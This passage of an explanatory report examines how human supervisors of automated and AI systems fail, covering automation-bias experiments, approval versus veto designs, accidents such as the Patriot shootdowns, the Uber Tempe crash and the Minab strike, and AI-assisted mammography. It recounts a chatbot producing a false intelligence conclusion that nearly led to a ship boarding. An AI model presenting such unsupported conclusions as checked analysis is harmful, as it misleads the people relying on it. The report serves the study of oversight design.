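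Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an adversary's from its wing taper, wing tips and tail. They completed five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds with a limit of 7 or 10 seconds and partly hidden aircraft. They answered, received a recommendation, and could then keep or change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation came from an "AI" or a "human analyst", whether they described the source as extensively tested or still in testing, and whether the recommendation was right. In a ninth condition, participants received no recommendation.

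| Measure | General public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Changed answer, well-tested source | 11.7% | 8.5% |
| Changed answer, source still in testing | 11.4% | 4.6% |
| Followed wrong AI advice (share of AI rounds analysed) | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Did not follow right AI advice (share of AI rounds analysed) | 45.1% | 44.4% |
| Adjusted chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |

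Cadets were less than half as likely as members of the public to follow wrong advice from the AI. After adjustment for practice score, AI background, attitudes to AI, age and sex, the 95% confidence intervals were 15.0–21.3% for the public and 4.4–12.1% for the cadets. These figures, like those for the AI rounds, cover only the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer for themselves.

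Cadets also considered how well tested the source was, which the public hardly did. Neither group cared much whether the source was an AI or a person. Cadets were more enthusiastic than the public about AI's benefits but less likely to think it was more accurate than humans. Kahn and colleagues had expected cadets to reject good advice less often than the public too, but they did not.

The comparison is encouraging, but part of the public's "bias" may have been good sense. With two possible answers, a practice score of 52% is little better than chance, and someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice. The adjustment for practice score should correct for this, but five practice rounds measure a person's skill only roughly.

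The figures for rejecting right advice are harder to accept. Kahn and colleagues write that they analysed only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets had five easier rounds each, and four ninths of those rounds, or about 524, should have included AI advice. The analysis includes 516, so it seems to cover nearly all of them, even rounds in which the AI confirmed a right answer and the cadet kept it. If so, the 44% greatly overstates how often cadets rejected good advice. The same problem would not explain the cadets' advantage with wrong advice. If they were right more often at first, as they were during practice, wrong advice would have contradicted them more often and given them more chances to be misled.

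Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer, and that they tested only errors of commission. They also can't show that military training caused the difference, because people weren't randomly assigned to West Point. Every participant answered before seeing the advice, which may reduce deference. People might defer more to a display that shows its label first.

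### Experts doing their own jobs

The cadets were not professional aircraft spotters, so their results may not show how people behave in work they know well. Ziadeh and Knoche tried to explain why nine studies in their review found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine had recruited online crowd workers, who earn more by finishing quickly, for tasks such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Two had used experts on tasks outside their normal work. Three had tested experts on realistic tasks and found much weaker evidence of bias. (These add up to ten, so the review must have counted one study twice or misclassified it.) All four studies that found no bias had experts doing tasks that suited them.

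This suggests that much of the bias reported in the literature comes from people who had no reason to care about the answer. Professionals may still be susceptible, because expertise, motivation and realism all changed together across these studies and nobody can tell which of them mattered. The studies also concerned recommendations that a person considers one at a time, so they don't rule out that even an expert, motivated radar operator could become complacent in the third hour of a night watch.

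Supervisors' attitudes to AI, as well as their expertise, affect how well they catch its errors. In an experiment reported in *Bias in the Loop* (2025), 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggestions. Participants who were sceptical of AI detected its errors more reliably and were more accurate overall, while those who favoured automation relied on it too much. A service that recruits volunteers to supervise its new drones may therefore attract people who favour automation and are less suited to the job.

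### What approval and veto do to attention

These problems affect approvers and supervisors differently. An approver has to respond to every case, so the work stops if she drifts off. But she can click without thinking, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* describes "approval fatigue" among people who confirm one request after another from a software agent. A supervisor goes for long periods without having to respond to anything, which is close to the conditions of Mackworth's clock test.

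The formulas from the river example show the effect of each failure. In that example, the drone makes 9 true reports and about 200 false ones. At the start, the commander responds to 60% of alerts in time, and accepts 95% of the true ones and 20% of the false ones. In the second row of the table, she responds to only 30%. In the third, she responds to 60% again but defers to the drone, accepting 99% of true alerts and 80% of false ones.

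| Commander | Approval: true actions | Approval: false actions | Veto: true actions | Veto: false actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.1 | 24 | 8.7 | 104 |
| Inattentive | 2.6 | 12 | 8.9 | 152 |
| Deferential | 5.3 | 96 | 8.9 | 176 |

Deference adds 72 false actions whether the design requires the commander's approval or gives the commander a veto. When approval is required, inattention halves the number of swimmers the drone tracks, and somebody will notice the unanswered requests. With a veto, inattention adds 48 false actions and leaves no such sign, because an unanswered alert looks the same as one the commander considered and accepted.

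The calculation can't establish which design makes people more inattentive or deferential. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system perormance* (2014) offers a little evidence in favour of approval. When a computer located and identified targets but pilots kept the final decision to release weapons, the pilots responded faster on a monitoring task than under full automation. This supports leaving people something to decide, but it doesn't show that approval is better than a veto, because the comparison was with full automation.

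Whether approvers slip into routine acceptance also depends on how often the machine's requests deserve approval. If 99 in 100 do, approvers get used to accepting them. On the river, 22 alerts in 23 are false, so a tired approver there is more likely to get used to rejecting them.

### Remedies

Rotation has some of the oldest evidence behind it. In Mackworth's experiments, people who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest avoided the usual decline. But two commanders who did this during a four-hour search would hand over seven times, and the incoming commander would need a minute or two each time to understand the situation. Rotation reduces fatigue and boredom but does little to reduce deference, because a rested commander can trust the drone as readily as a tired one.

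Inserting test targets makes targets appear more often. Airport scanners can add pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real bags and immediately show the screener whether the weapon was real. The closest experimental support comes from Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007), who gave people short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback. Participants then kept a better criterion for reporting targets while searching for rare ones without feedback. This differs somewhat from inserting targets into live work, but the principle is similar.

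Adding 90 artificial swimmers to the river pictures would raise the base rate from 0.1% to about 1%. The software would have to reveal that each one was artificial as soon as the commander responded, before she sent a boat. The artificial swimmers would also have to resemble the real swimmers the drone tends to miss, or she would only learn to spot fakes. To test whether she defers to the software, the service would instead need real pictures of logs that the software deliberately labels "person".

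Asking people to make their own judgement before they see the machine's has better support than most remedies for deference. Ziadeh and Knoche report that showing a recommendation first increased reliance on the AI, while letting people form their own hypothesis first led to more appropriate use and more accurate decisions. This agrees with Kunar's results for mammograms. *Confirmation bias* (2025) also lists delaying the machine's prediction as a proposed strategy. A supervisor of six drones could make a judgement first for only a sample of the drones' sightings.

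Periodic manual work addresses complacency, and perhaps skill loss. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) used nearly the same flight simulation as the 1992 experiment, but had some participants monitor the gauges by hand for ten minutes in the middle of the second of three sessions. Before then, everyone had been poor at noticing the software's failures. Afterwards, those who had monitored by hand caught significantly more failures than the others. In a separate experiment in the 1992 report, people switched between manual and automated control every ten minutes, with no lasting harm to their performance. Nobody has shown that ten minutes of ordinary flying prepares a person for an emergency. That preparation probably requires a simulator.

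Training seems to work better when people experience failures than when they only hear about them. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people diagnose faults in a simulated plant with an automated aid, and let some of them encounter the aid's rare failures during training. Those people later checked its advice more thoroughly, though still not completely. The West Point results could reflect a benefit from broader military and AI education, but Kahn and colleagues concede that they don't demonstrate one.

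Another approach is to make people think more before they accept a recommendation. In their review *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, Romeo and Conti (2025) conclude that explanations often fail to reduce automation bias, and that people become less complacent about wrong advice when they put more effort into verifying it. Jovchevski and colleagues propose "reflection machines", which question people about their reasons, and "defeaters", which present grounds for doubting the recommendation.

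Requiring extra effort can backfire if it comes at the wrong step. In *Bias in the Loop*, requiring people to correct the errors they flagged made them less engaged and more likely to accept wrong suggestions, since each flag meant more work. On the commander's tablet, rejecting a sighting should therefore take one tap, while accepting it might require her to mark the swimmer's head in the picture. A designer can build this into an approval screen fairly easily. In a veto design, the drone proceeds if she does nothing, so there is no acceptance step where the designer could add the marking task.

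## Accidents and near misses in supervised sensing systems

Experiments can study inattention, deference or a poor display separately, but real accidents usually combine several of them. Accidents also involve things that experiments leave out, such as radio equipment that hasn't arrived or a text message that nobody notices. "Supervised" covers very different arrangements in the cases below, and in several of them nobody could veto a machine's action.

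### Two Patriot shootings

Patriot is a US air-defence system. Its radar tracks objects, and its software sorts them into aircraft and kinds of missile. In semi-automatic mode, a launch needs an operator's approval, while in automatic mode the system launches unless someone stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 23 March. A British Ministry of Defence board of inquiry reported in 2004 that the software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The operators saw the symbol for such a missile coming straight at them. They sent the electronic challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically and got no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both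 airmen.

According to the board, the crew launched the missile themselves, which makes them approvers for this decision. They had little information besides the symbol. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked most of the wider air picture. The software's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile covered weapons from around the world instead of those Iraq was likely to have. The board thought the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed if the crew had held fire, but the crew had been trained to react quickly and trust the system.

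The second aircraft was a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet, whose pilot died when it was shot down over Iraq on 2 April. The US military has published less about this case. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the radar reported a ballistic missile that didn't exist, probably because of interference between radars. The officer in charge ordered the launchers from standby to ready, apparently as a preparation. Because the system was in automatic mode, it fired at once. If that account is right, the officer could prevent a launch only by keeping the launchers on standby, and unintentionally approved one by ordering them to ready.

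A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that its crews had learned to trust the software. Automatic operation suits a heavy missile attack, when crews have no time to consider each target, but in 2003 there were few enemy missiles and many friendly aircraft in the sky. The task force also noted that the electronic challenge had performed poorly in earlier exercises, so its failure was foreseeable.

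John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot since its early years, put much of the blame on training. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he argued that crews practised routine drills instead of learning to judge when the machine might be wrong, and that an automated Patriot with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic. His argument fits the Tornado case. The crew could have doubted the symbol if they had known how rarely Iraq could fire such a missile and how many friendly jets were flying home that night. The inquiry found that their training had covered generic threats instead of Iraq's and done little to prepare them for false alarms.

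### Five seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car was driving itself, and an operator sat behind the wheel to supervise it. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the investigation report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), gives an unusually full record of what the sensors and the operator were doing.

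| Seconds before impact | What the software did | What the operator did |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drove at about 44 mph | Looked down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detected the woman by radar and labeled her a vehicle | Looked down |
| 5.2 | Labeled her an unknown object | Looked down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "unknown" | Looked down |
| 2.6 | Labeled her a bicycle, not in the car's path | Looked down |
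| 1.5 | Labeled her unknown again and planned to steer around her | Looked down |
| 1.2 | Labeled her a bicycle in the car's path and held back from braking for one second | Looked up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and began a plan to slow gradually | Looked at the road |
| 0.02 | Handed over control | Turned the steering wheel |

The sensors detected the woman in good time, but the software mispredicted her path because it ignored an object's earlier positions whenever the object's label changed. It treated a person walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects, most of which appeared to be standing still or travelling along the next lane. The software never labeled her a pedestrian, and it wasn't designed to allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

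Uber had also limited what the car could do in an emergency. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a very abrupt change in braking, the software delayed braking for one second so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over. Uber told investigators it wanted to prevent violent manoeuvres caused by false alarms. After that second, the car would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if this would avoid the collision entirely. Otherwise, it slowed gradually and sounded an alert.

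The operator supervised a car that drove by default, which is a human-on-the-loop design. For hard braking in the last second, however, the car depended on her to act, as in a human-in-the-loop design, and it gave no alert when the one-second delay in braking began. Uber also expected its operators to intervene only when a collision was imminent, not merely because the software had misjudged an object. That left them waiting until the car was about to delay its own braking.

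The stopping distance shows how little time was left by then. Police estimated that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g, or about 9 metres per second squared. At 20 metres per second (about 45 mph), it would stop in

20² / (2 × 9) ≈ 22 metres

The car covered that distance in 1.1 seconds, so even with perfect brakes and instant reactions, the operator would have had to brake at least 1.1 seconds before impact to avoid the collision. She looked up too late to stop the car but might still have slowed it. The alert came 0.9 seconds after the last moment when she could have stopped.

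The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The woman was in the road for at least 5.6 seconds, which leaves about 4.5 seconds to notice her, understand the danger and brake. Drivers in takeover studies took 2.72 seconds on average. Investigators who visited the site at the same time of night found visibility considerably better than the dashboard video suggests. The video shows her only in the last 2 seconds, which would have left 0.9 seconds to respond.

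According to phone records, the operator was streaming a television show. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. She had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's test cars had covered it about 50,000 times. The NTSB names her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and calls her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. It lists Uber's poor oversight as a contributing factor. The company had a camera pointing at its operators but rarely checked the recordings, and it had recently removed the second operator from each car.

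Uber had also removed a safeguard that needed no supervisor. The Volvo it used came with its own collision warning and automatic braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Both companies said the two systems could not run together because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked at 1.4 seconds. Without any response from the driver, the car would have avoided her in 17 of the variations and struck her at under 10 mph in the other three.

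The simulation assumed perfectly working sensors, so the real result might have been worse. To stop in time, the operator would have had to react within 1.4 seconds of the warning, and many drivers take longer. The automatic brakes would have helped however long she took. After the crash, Uber kept Volvo's system on during tests, allowed its own software to brake hard to reduce the force of a crash, stopped discarding an object's history when its label changed, and put a second operator back in the car.

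### A cancelled alert in Baltimore County

On 20 October 2025, police officers with drawn guns surrounded a 16-year-old student outside Kenwood High School in Maryland, then handcuffed and searched him. He was unarmed and had been waiting for a ride home after football practice with a bag of crisps. The school's AI gun detector, Omnilert, had flagged him on camera about 20 minutes earlier, but the reviewers responsible for checking the alert had already cancelled it.

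Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) explains that trained safety staff review every Omnilert alert and either validate or cancel it, and that they call the police only if they validate it. In this human-in-the-loop design, the police should not be sent if the safety staff do not respond. Principals and other staff also get the alerts and cancellations, but only for information.

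The system sent the alert at 7:04 p.m. By 7:06, the school system's executive director of safety, a school safety manager and a state safe-schools facilitator who worked with the county police had reviewed and cancelled it. At 7:17, the principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after hours. The first officer arrived at 7:23, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

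The principal hadn't seen the cancellation. The state's inspector general for education investigated, and The Baltimore Banner reported the findings. The principal had opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The inspector general found that someone zooming in on a phone this way could miss the text announcing the cancellation. The principal noticed it only after trying to reach the safety staff and speaking to the police, who had by then cleared the grounds.

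The reviewers had enough time and made the right decision within two minutes. The failure came afterwards, because the alert had gone to 15 people, ten of them in the police department. Any of them could start a police response by telephone without going through the review process, as the principal did. The principal's call reported a person with a weapon, although the alert was only for a possible gun and the reviewers had ruled it out. The arriving officers therefore had no reason to think that the report came from an automated alert.

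The cause of the alert is less clear. A company spokesperson said that the lighting on the crisp bag and other problems with the image made the bag look like a gun. The inspector general attributed the alert to the position and angle of the student's hand. WMAR-2 News' *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert* describes officers looking at the picture afterwards and deciding that it looked more like a bag. However, they already knew that the student had no gun, which makes the picture much easier to interpret.

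The student's family suspected racial bias. The Baltimore Banner reported that the inspector general found none, reasoning that the software considers only a moving object and not a person's race. This reasoning is weak because a detector can make more mistakes with some groups of people even if race is not an input. Checking for this requires comparing false-alarm rates across groups.

The school superintendent said that the program worked as intended by signaling an alert for people to examine. That fairly describes the detector and the reviewers. Fewer than 1% of the thousands of alerts since 2023 had required calling the police, so sending every alert straight to the police would have been far worse. But the program also included the text messages. The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people get alerts and having everyone use the Omnilert app so that they all see the same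 thing. A simpler safeguard would be to mark the picture "cancelled" as soon as the reviewers reject it, so that anyone who opens the link late sees their decision.

### A chatbot's report about a Chinese ship

In the next two cases, people made the decisions, using information that AI had helped to prepare or organise. Both cases have come up in the debate about keeping a human "in the loop", although neither involved a supervisor who could veto a machine's action.

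On 18 September 2026, CNN reported that the US military had come close to boarding a Chinese ship in the Middle East that spring, during the war with Iran. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributes the account to four anonymous sources. According to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, an analyst at a special operations command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted signals and produced the false conclusion that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn this conclusion into a standard intelligence report, which military officials treated like any other.

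Officials looked more closely at the report shortly before the planned operation. They discovered that AI had helped produce it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

In the account relayed by the Azerbaijani news agency Report (2026), all four sources said the military had moved to intercept the ship. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said aircraft were already in the air. Only one said the episode "almost started a war". Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* describes a near attack, which goes further than the planned boarding the sources described. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying or which chatbot the analyst had used, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions.

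If the sources are right, the AI made an error in situation assessment, and the second use of AI made that error harder to catch. A raw chatbot answer would probably have prompted questions, but in the standard format it looked like the work of an analyst who had checked the evidence. The missing provenance mattered more than any lack of human oversight, since several people were able to stop the operation and eventually did.

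Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, calls the incident an apparent textbook case of automation bias. That goes a little beyond the evidence, because nobody has reported whether the analyst ignored contrary information, never looked for any, or had no means of checking. The officials who received the report can hardly have deferred to a machine if they didn't know one was involved. Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer whom Keating interviewed, said that bad intelligence officers had always failed to question their data or explain its uncertainty. In her view, AI makes it easier to feel confident while knowing less about where the data came from.

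### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, a US strike hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) gives a toll of at least 168 people, citing UN and Iranian officials. Later reports give somewhat different numbers.

The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, on land that had once been inside the base. Satellite images analysed by Amnesty International show that a wall between the two sites appeared between 2013 and 2016, so the sensors had recorded the change years before the strike. The school also had a website by the time of the strike.

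Suspicion soon fell on the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals and helps planners choose targets. Military Times reports that Maven used Anthropic's Claude model to rank targets and draft legal justifications. More than 120 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked the Pentagon whether AI had identified the school as a target and whether a person had verified it.

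The Pentagon has not released its investigation, but officials familiar with it have described its findings to reporters. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* draws on Bloomberg's account, and Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* draws on a Washington Post account. Public evidence supports some of the claims much better than others.

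| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| The school had been separate from the base for years | Satellite images |
| The main targeting database still listed the site as military | Officials describing the unreleased investigation |
| An analyst noted changes in 2019, in a system not connected to that database | Officials describing the unreleased investigation |
| Staff relied heavily on Maven and apparently expected it to spot outdated intelligence | Officials' accounts; Palantir says this was not its responsibility |
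| AI chose the school as a target by itself | Not established by the reporting |

The commander of US forces in the region said that people kept the final authority over what to attack. This shows that the process formally required human approval, but not what the people who approved this target looked at. They would have had no reason to object if they saw only the database entry, but they might have noticed a playground and sports markings if they saw a recent satellite image.

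Former military officials told the news outlet Semafor that humans, not AI, were to blame because people had supplied the outdated data. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Both claims could be true, but the software's speed may still have mattered. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. The time spent on each target may have been longer, because many people worked on them and some of the preparation probably took place well before the war. But a process that can produce targets faster than people can check each target's history needs another way to catch outdated entries.

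If the officials' accounts are accurate, staff trusted Maven to find bad data, while the company thought that was the military's job. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Pentagon's Maven project, offers a different explanation, which is that the checks were weak before the software arrived. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, he said that nothing excuses a command that fails to verify its intelligence. He also said that military targeting had withered as a profession over two decades, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to do the work.

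The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reports that US Central Command responded by tightening its procedures and expanding its use of AI to verify intelligence. Keating, citing Bloomberg, adds that Palantir upgraded Maven to review the underlying intelligence again before making recommendations. The new check could catch errors in the database if it compares the entries with recent images or with notes in other systems, but not if it only rereads the same database.

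### What Petrov knew

Stanislav Petrov is the usual example of a person who overruled a machine and was right. On 26 September 1983, he was the duty officer at a Soviet command centre that received satellite warnings of US missile launches. The computers reported one launch and then four more. Keating writes that Petrov decided not to alert his superiors, but Petrov later told interviewers that he telephoned them to report a false alarm. Investigators later traced the warning to sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

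He wasn't a supervisor with a veto either, because the satellites could not launch anything. He was one of several people between their warning and any decision to retaliate, so historians disagree about how close his decision came to preventing a war.

Petrov had several reasons, independent of the alarm, to doubt it. He had learned that a US first strike would involve a massive number of missiles, but the computers showed five. The satellite system was new, and Petrov, an engineer who knew it well, didn't fully trust it. Staff who checked the satellites' pictures could not see a missile, and ground radar had not detected one. The lack of a radar detection was weak evidence at first, because radar could detect missiles only after they rose above the horizon.

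The number of missiles was probably his best clue. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of false alarms show only a handful of missiles, but only 2% of real attacks would begin with so few. Seeing five missiles would then divide the odds of a real attack by 0.9/0.02, or 45. The computers apparently gave the warning their highest confidence rating, but that rating was not based on whether such an attack made sense.

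Petrov's knowledge could also have misled him. If the United States had opened with a few missiles against Soviet command centres, the same reasoning would have led him to dismiss a real attack. He told interviewers that he was never certain.

### Comparing the cases

For each case, the table shows what would have happened if the person had done nothing, what information the person had, and which step failed.

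| Case | If the person did nothing | What the person had | Time to act | Where the chain broke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado | Apparently no launch | A missile symbol and no friendly reply | About 1 minute | Classification, communications, training |
| Hornet | Launch, once the launchers were ready | A false missile track | Not established | Detection, choice of mode |
| Tempe | The car drove on | A view of the road, but no useful alert | Up to 5.6 seconds | Prediction, braking design, attention, company oversight |
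| Baltimore County | No police | A cancelled alert, seen without the cancellation | 11 minutes from cancellation to call | Communication after review |
| Chinese ship | No boarding | A report in the standard format | Not established | Situation assessment, provenance |
| Minab | No strike, by the official account | An outdated record; the rest is unknown | Not established | Database, verification |
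| Petrov | No report from him | The warning and his own reasons to doubt it | Minutes | Detection, which he caught |

The machine could act without a person's approval in only two of the cases, the Hornet and Tempe, so the list can't establish that a veto is more dangerous than approval. The cases do show that approval offers little protection when the approver has only the machine's conclusion, or when people can bypass the approver.

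In several of the failures, a person or system already had the right information, but it didn't reach the step where it was needed. An analyst had noted changes at Minab, the reviewers in Baltimore County had cancelled the alert, and the Uber car had recorded a series of positions that showed someone crossing the road. More time would have helped the Tornado crew, and an earlier alert would probably have helped the operator in Tempe. The principal in Baltimore County had 11 minutes, and more time might not have helped as long as the principal didn't see the cancellation.

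The Tempe crash is the only case with a clearly inattentive supervisor, and it also shows why accidents are poor evidence of how much inattention matters. About 23 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road, the operator had looked down continuously for 26.5 seconds, but nothing happened because nobody was crossing. Investigators often find that a driver was distracted before a crash, but estimating how often distraction leads to a crash requires records of ordinary trips, including those where an operator noticed a hazard and braked in time.

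The choice of denominator can change a failure rate enormously. Patriot batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft in 2003, so 18% of their engagements were against friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board's task force counted 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft and about 60 Patriot batteries, and estimated that there had been millions of occasions when a battery could have misidentified a friendly aircraft. If there were 2 million such occasions, the rate would be one in a million. The 18% figure is useful for deciding how far to trust a launch, and the one-in-a-million figure for estimating a pilot's risk in flying past a battery. Neither figure measures how well the crews supervised, because nobody recorded how many false targets they rejected.

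Near misses are an even more selective sample. The public knows about the Chinese ship only because people spoke to CNN, and mistakes that officials caught earlier may never be reported. Petrov is famous because the warning was false and he rejected it. One correct rejection can't show whether an officer is good at telling real warnings from false ones or is merely reluctant to believe any warning.

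## How the three designs compare in use

To tell whether another design would have done better, researchers need a trial or a record that includes ordinary cases as well as accidents. Direct comparisons of approval, veto and full automation are rare and come from small laboratory studies, such as Endsley and Kiris's navigation experiment and Cummings and Mitchell's simulation with four aircraft. Trials of breast-cancer screening are far larger. They are relevant to the choice of design because they compare ways of dividing the work between software and radiologists, although the main ones did not include a veto.

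### Two radiologists or one

In Sweden, two radiologists traditionally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this arrangement or to AI-supported reading. In the AI group, software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* explains. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

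Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues reported the effect on workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and Josefsson, 2026) reported the cancers that screening had not found. The detection rates in the table appear in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper.

| Measure | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
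|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are cancers diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* described the result as "fewer missed cancer cases", but the difference between 82 interval cancers with AI support and 93 without it could easily be due to chance. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers did meet their aim of showing that AI support would not raise the interval cancer rate by more than 20%.

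The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant but needs careful interpretation. The percentages imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, a difference of 76, but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have come to light within two years otherwise. Finding them early may still help, and the position paper argues that it did, because most were small, invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes. But the AI group also had 23 more in-situ cancers, which are confined to where they began, and some of those might never have caused harm.

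In both MASAI groups, a radiologist had to read every scan, so both designs required a person's decision. The trial compared two readers for every scan with one or two readers, as chosen by software. It didn't compare requiring a person's approval with giving the person only a veto, or with having no person at all. It also can't separate the effect of the risk scores from the effect of the marks on the images.

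### Scans that nobody reads

Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* describes a trial in Córdoba, Spain, in which Esperanza Elías-Cabot and colleagues compared two ways of reading the mammograms of 31,301 women. In the standard method, two radiologists read every scan. In the alternative, most scans were low-risk and software declared them normal without a radiologist, while two radiologists with AI support read the rest.

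The alternative cut the radiologists' workload by 63.6% and raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. It also raised the share of women called back for more tests from 4.8% to 5.5%. That comes to about 31 more cancers and 220 more recalls, or seven extra recalls for each extra cancer. Both increases came from ordinary digital mammograms. With tomosynthesis, which builds up a three-dimensional picture of the breast, detection and recall stayed about the same.

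The overall gain does not show how many cancers, if any, the software wrongly cleared in the unread scans, because AI support may have made up for them by helping radiologists find more cancers in the scans they did read. Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026) separate the two effects in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*. They ran the open-source model Mirai on 114,229 old mammograms and compared its scores with radiologists' decisions at the time. This was a simulation, so it did not affect any woman's care.

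| Result | Software clears 36% of scans | Software clears 75% of scans |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared cancers that radiologists had caught | 30 | 141 |
| Cleared cancers that radiologists had also missed | 19 | 82 |
| Cancers missed by radiologists in the remaining scans | 129 | 66 |
| Healthy women whom radiologists had recalled from the cleared scans | 2,444 | 5,803 |

Radiologists might catch some cancers they would otherwise have missed if they had fewer, more suspicious scans to read. If the software clears 36% of the scans, they would have to catch 30 of the 129 such cancers in the remaining scans, or 23%, to make up for the losses. Bernstein and colleagues illustrate the calculation with 30%, which they stress is hypothetical. If the software clears 75%, no improvement would be enough, because catching all 66 such cancers in the remaining scans would still leave 75 more missed cancers than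 before. But clearing that many scans would also spare 5,803 healthy women a recall.

Different software can give a very different result. *AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study* reports a similar calculation for 99,489 women in Norway. Clearing 70.8% of their scans would have missed 21 of the 688 cancers found at screening, or 3.1%. In Bernstein and colleagues' simulation, clearing 75% missed 141 of 716, or 20%. The populations differed as well as the models, so these figures can't show which software is better. But a hospital can't rely on another study's figures to decide what share of scans can safely go unread.

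Reviews of screening describe several other arrangements. The table lists those from *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* alongside the one used in the MASAI trial, and shows who decides each kind of result.

| Arrangement | Who can declare a scan normal | Who can recall a woman |
|---|---|---|
| MASAI | Radiologists | Radiologists |
| Software replaces one of two readers | Radiologist and software together, with a specialist settling disagreements | The same |
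| Either reader can recall | Radiologist and software must agree | Radiologist or software alone |
| Software clears low scores | Software alone for low scores, radiologists for the rest | Radiologists |
| Software clears low scores and recalls high ones | Software alone for low scores, a radiologist for the middle | Software alone for high scores, a radiologist for the middle |

In some of these cells a person must approve results before they go out, and in others no person is involved, but none has a supervisor who can stop a result before it is sent. A screening service could create that role fairly easily, since nobody needs a normal result within seconds. The software could prepare the letters for low-risk scans and send them after three days unless a radiologist objected. This would be better than automatic clearing only if the radiologist looked at some of the scans, perhaps those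 just below the threshold plus a random sample.

Supervision after the event is the more common proposal. According to Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting*, Elías-Cabot and colleagues want automated checks of image quality and continuous monitoring of the software before hospitals leave scans unread. The need for image quality checks is easy to overlook because a radiologist who opens a blurred scan can ask for another, even though spotting blur isn't the main job.

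### An officer between the alert and the stop

Police use of live facial recognition also combines human review with decisions that software makes alone. Cameras film people in a public place, and software compares each face with a watchlist. When it finds a possible match, an officer compares the two pictures and decides whether to approach the person. When it finds no match, it deletes the image immediately without an officer seeing it.

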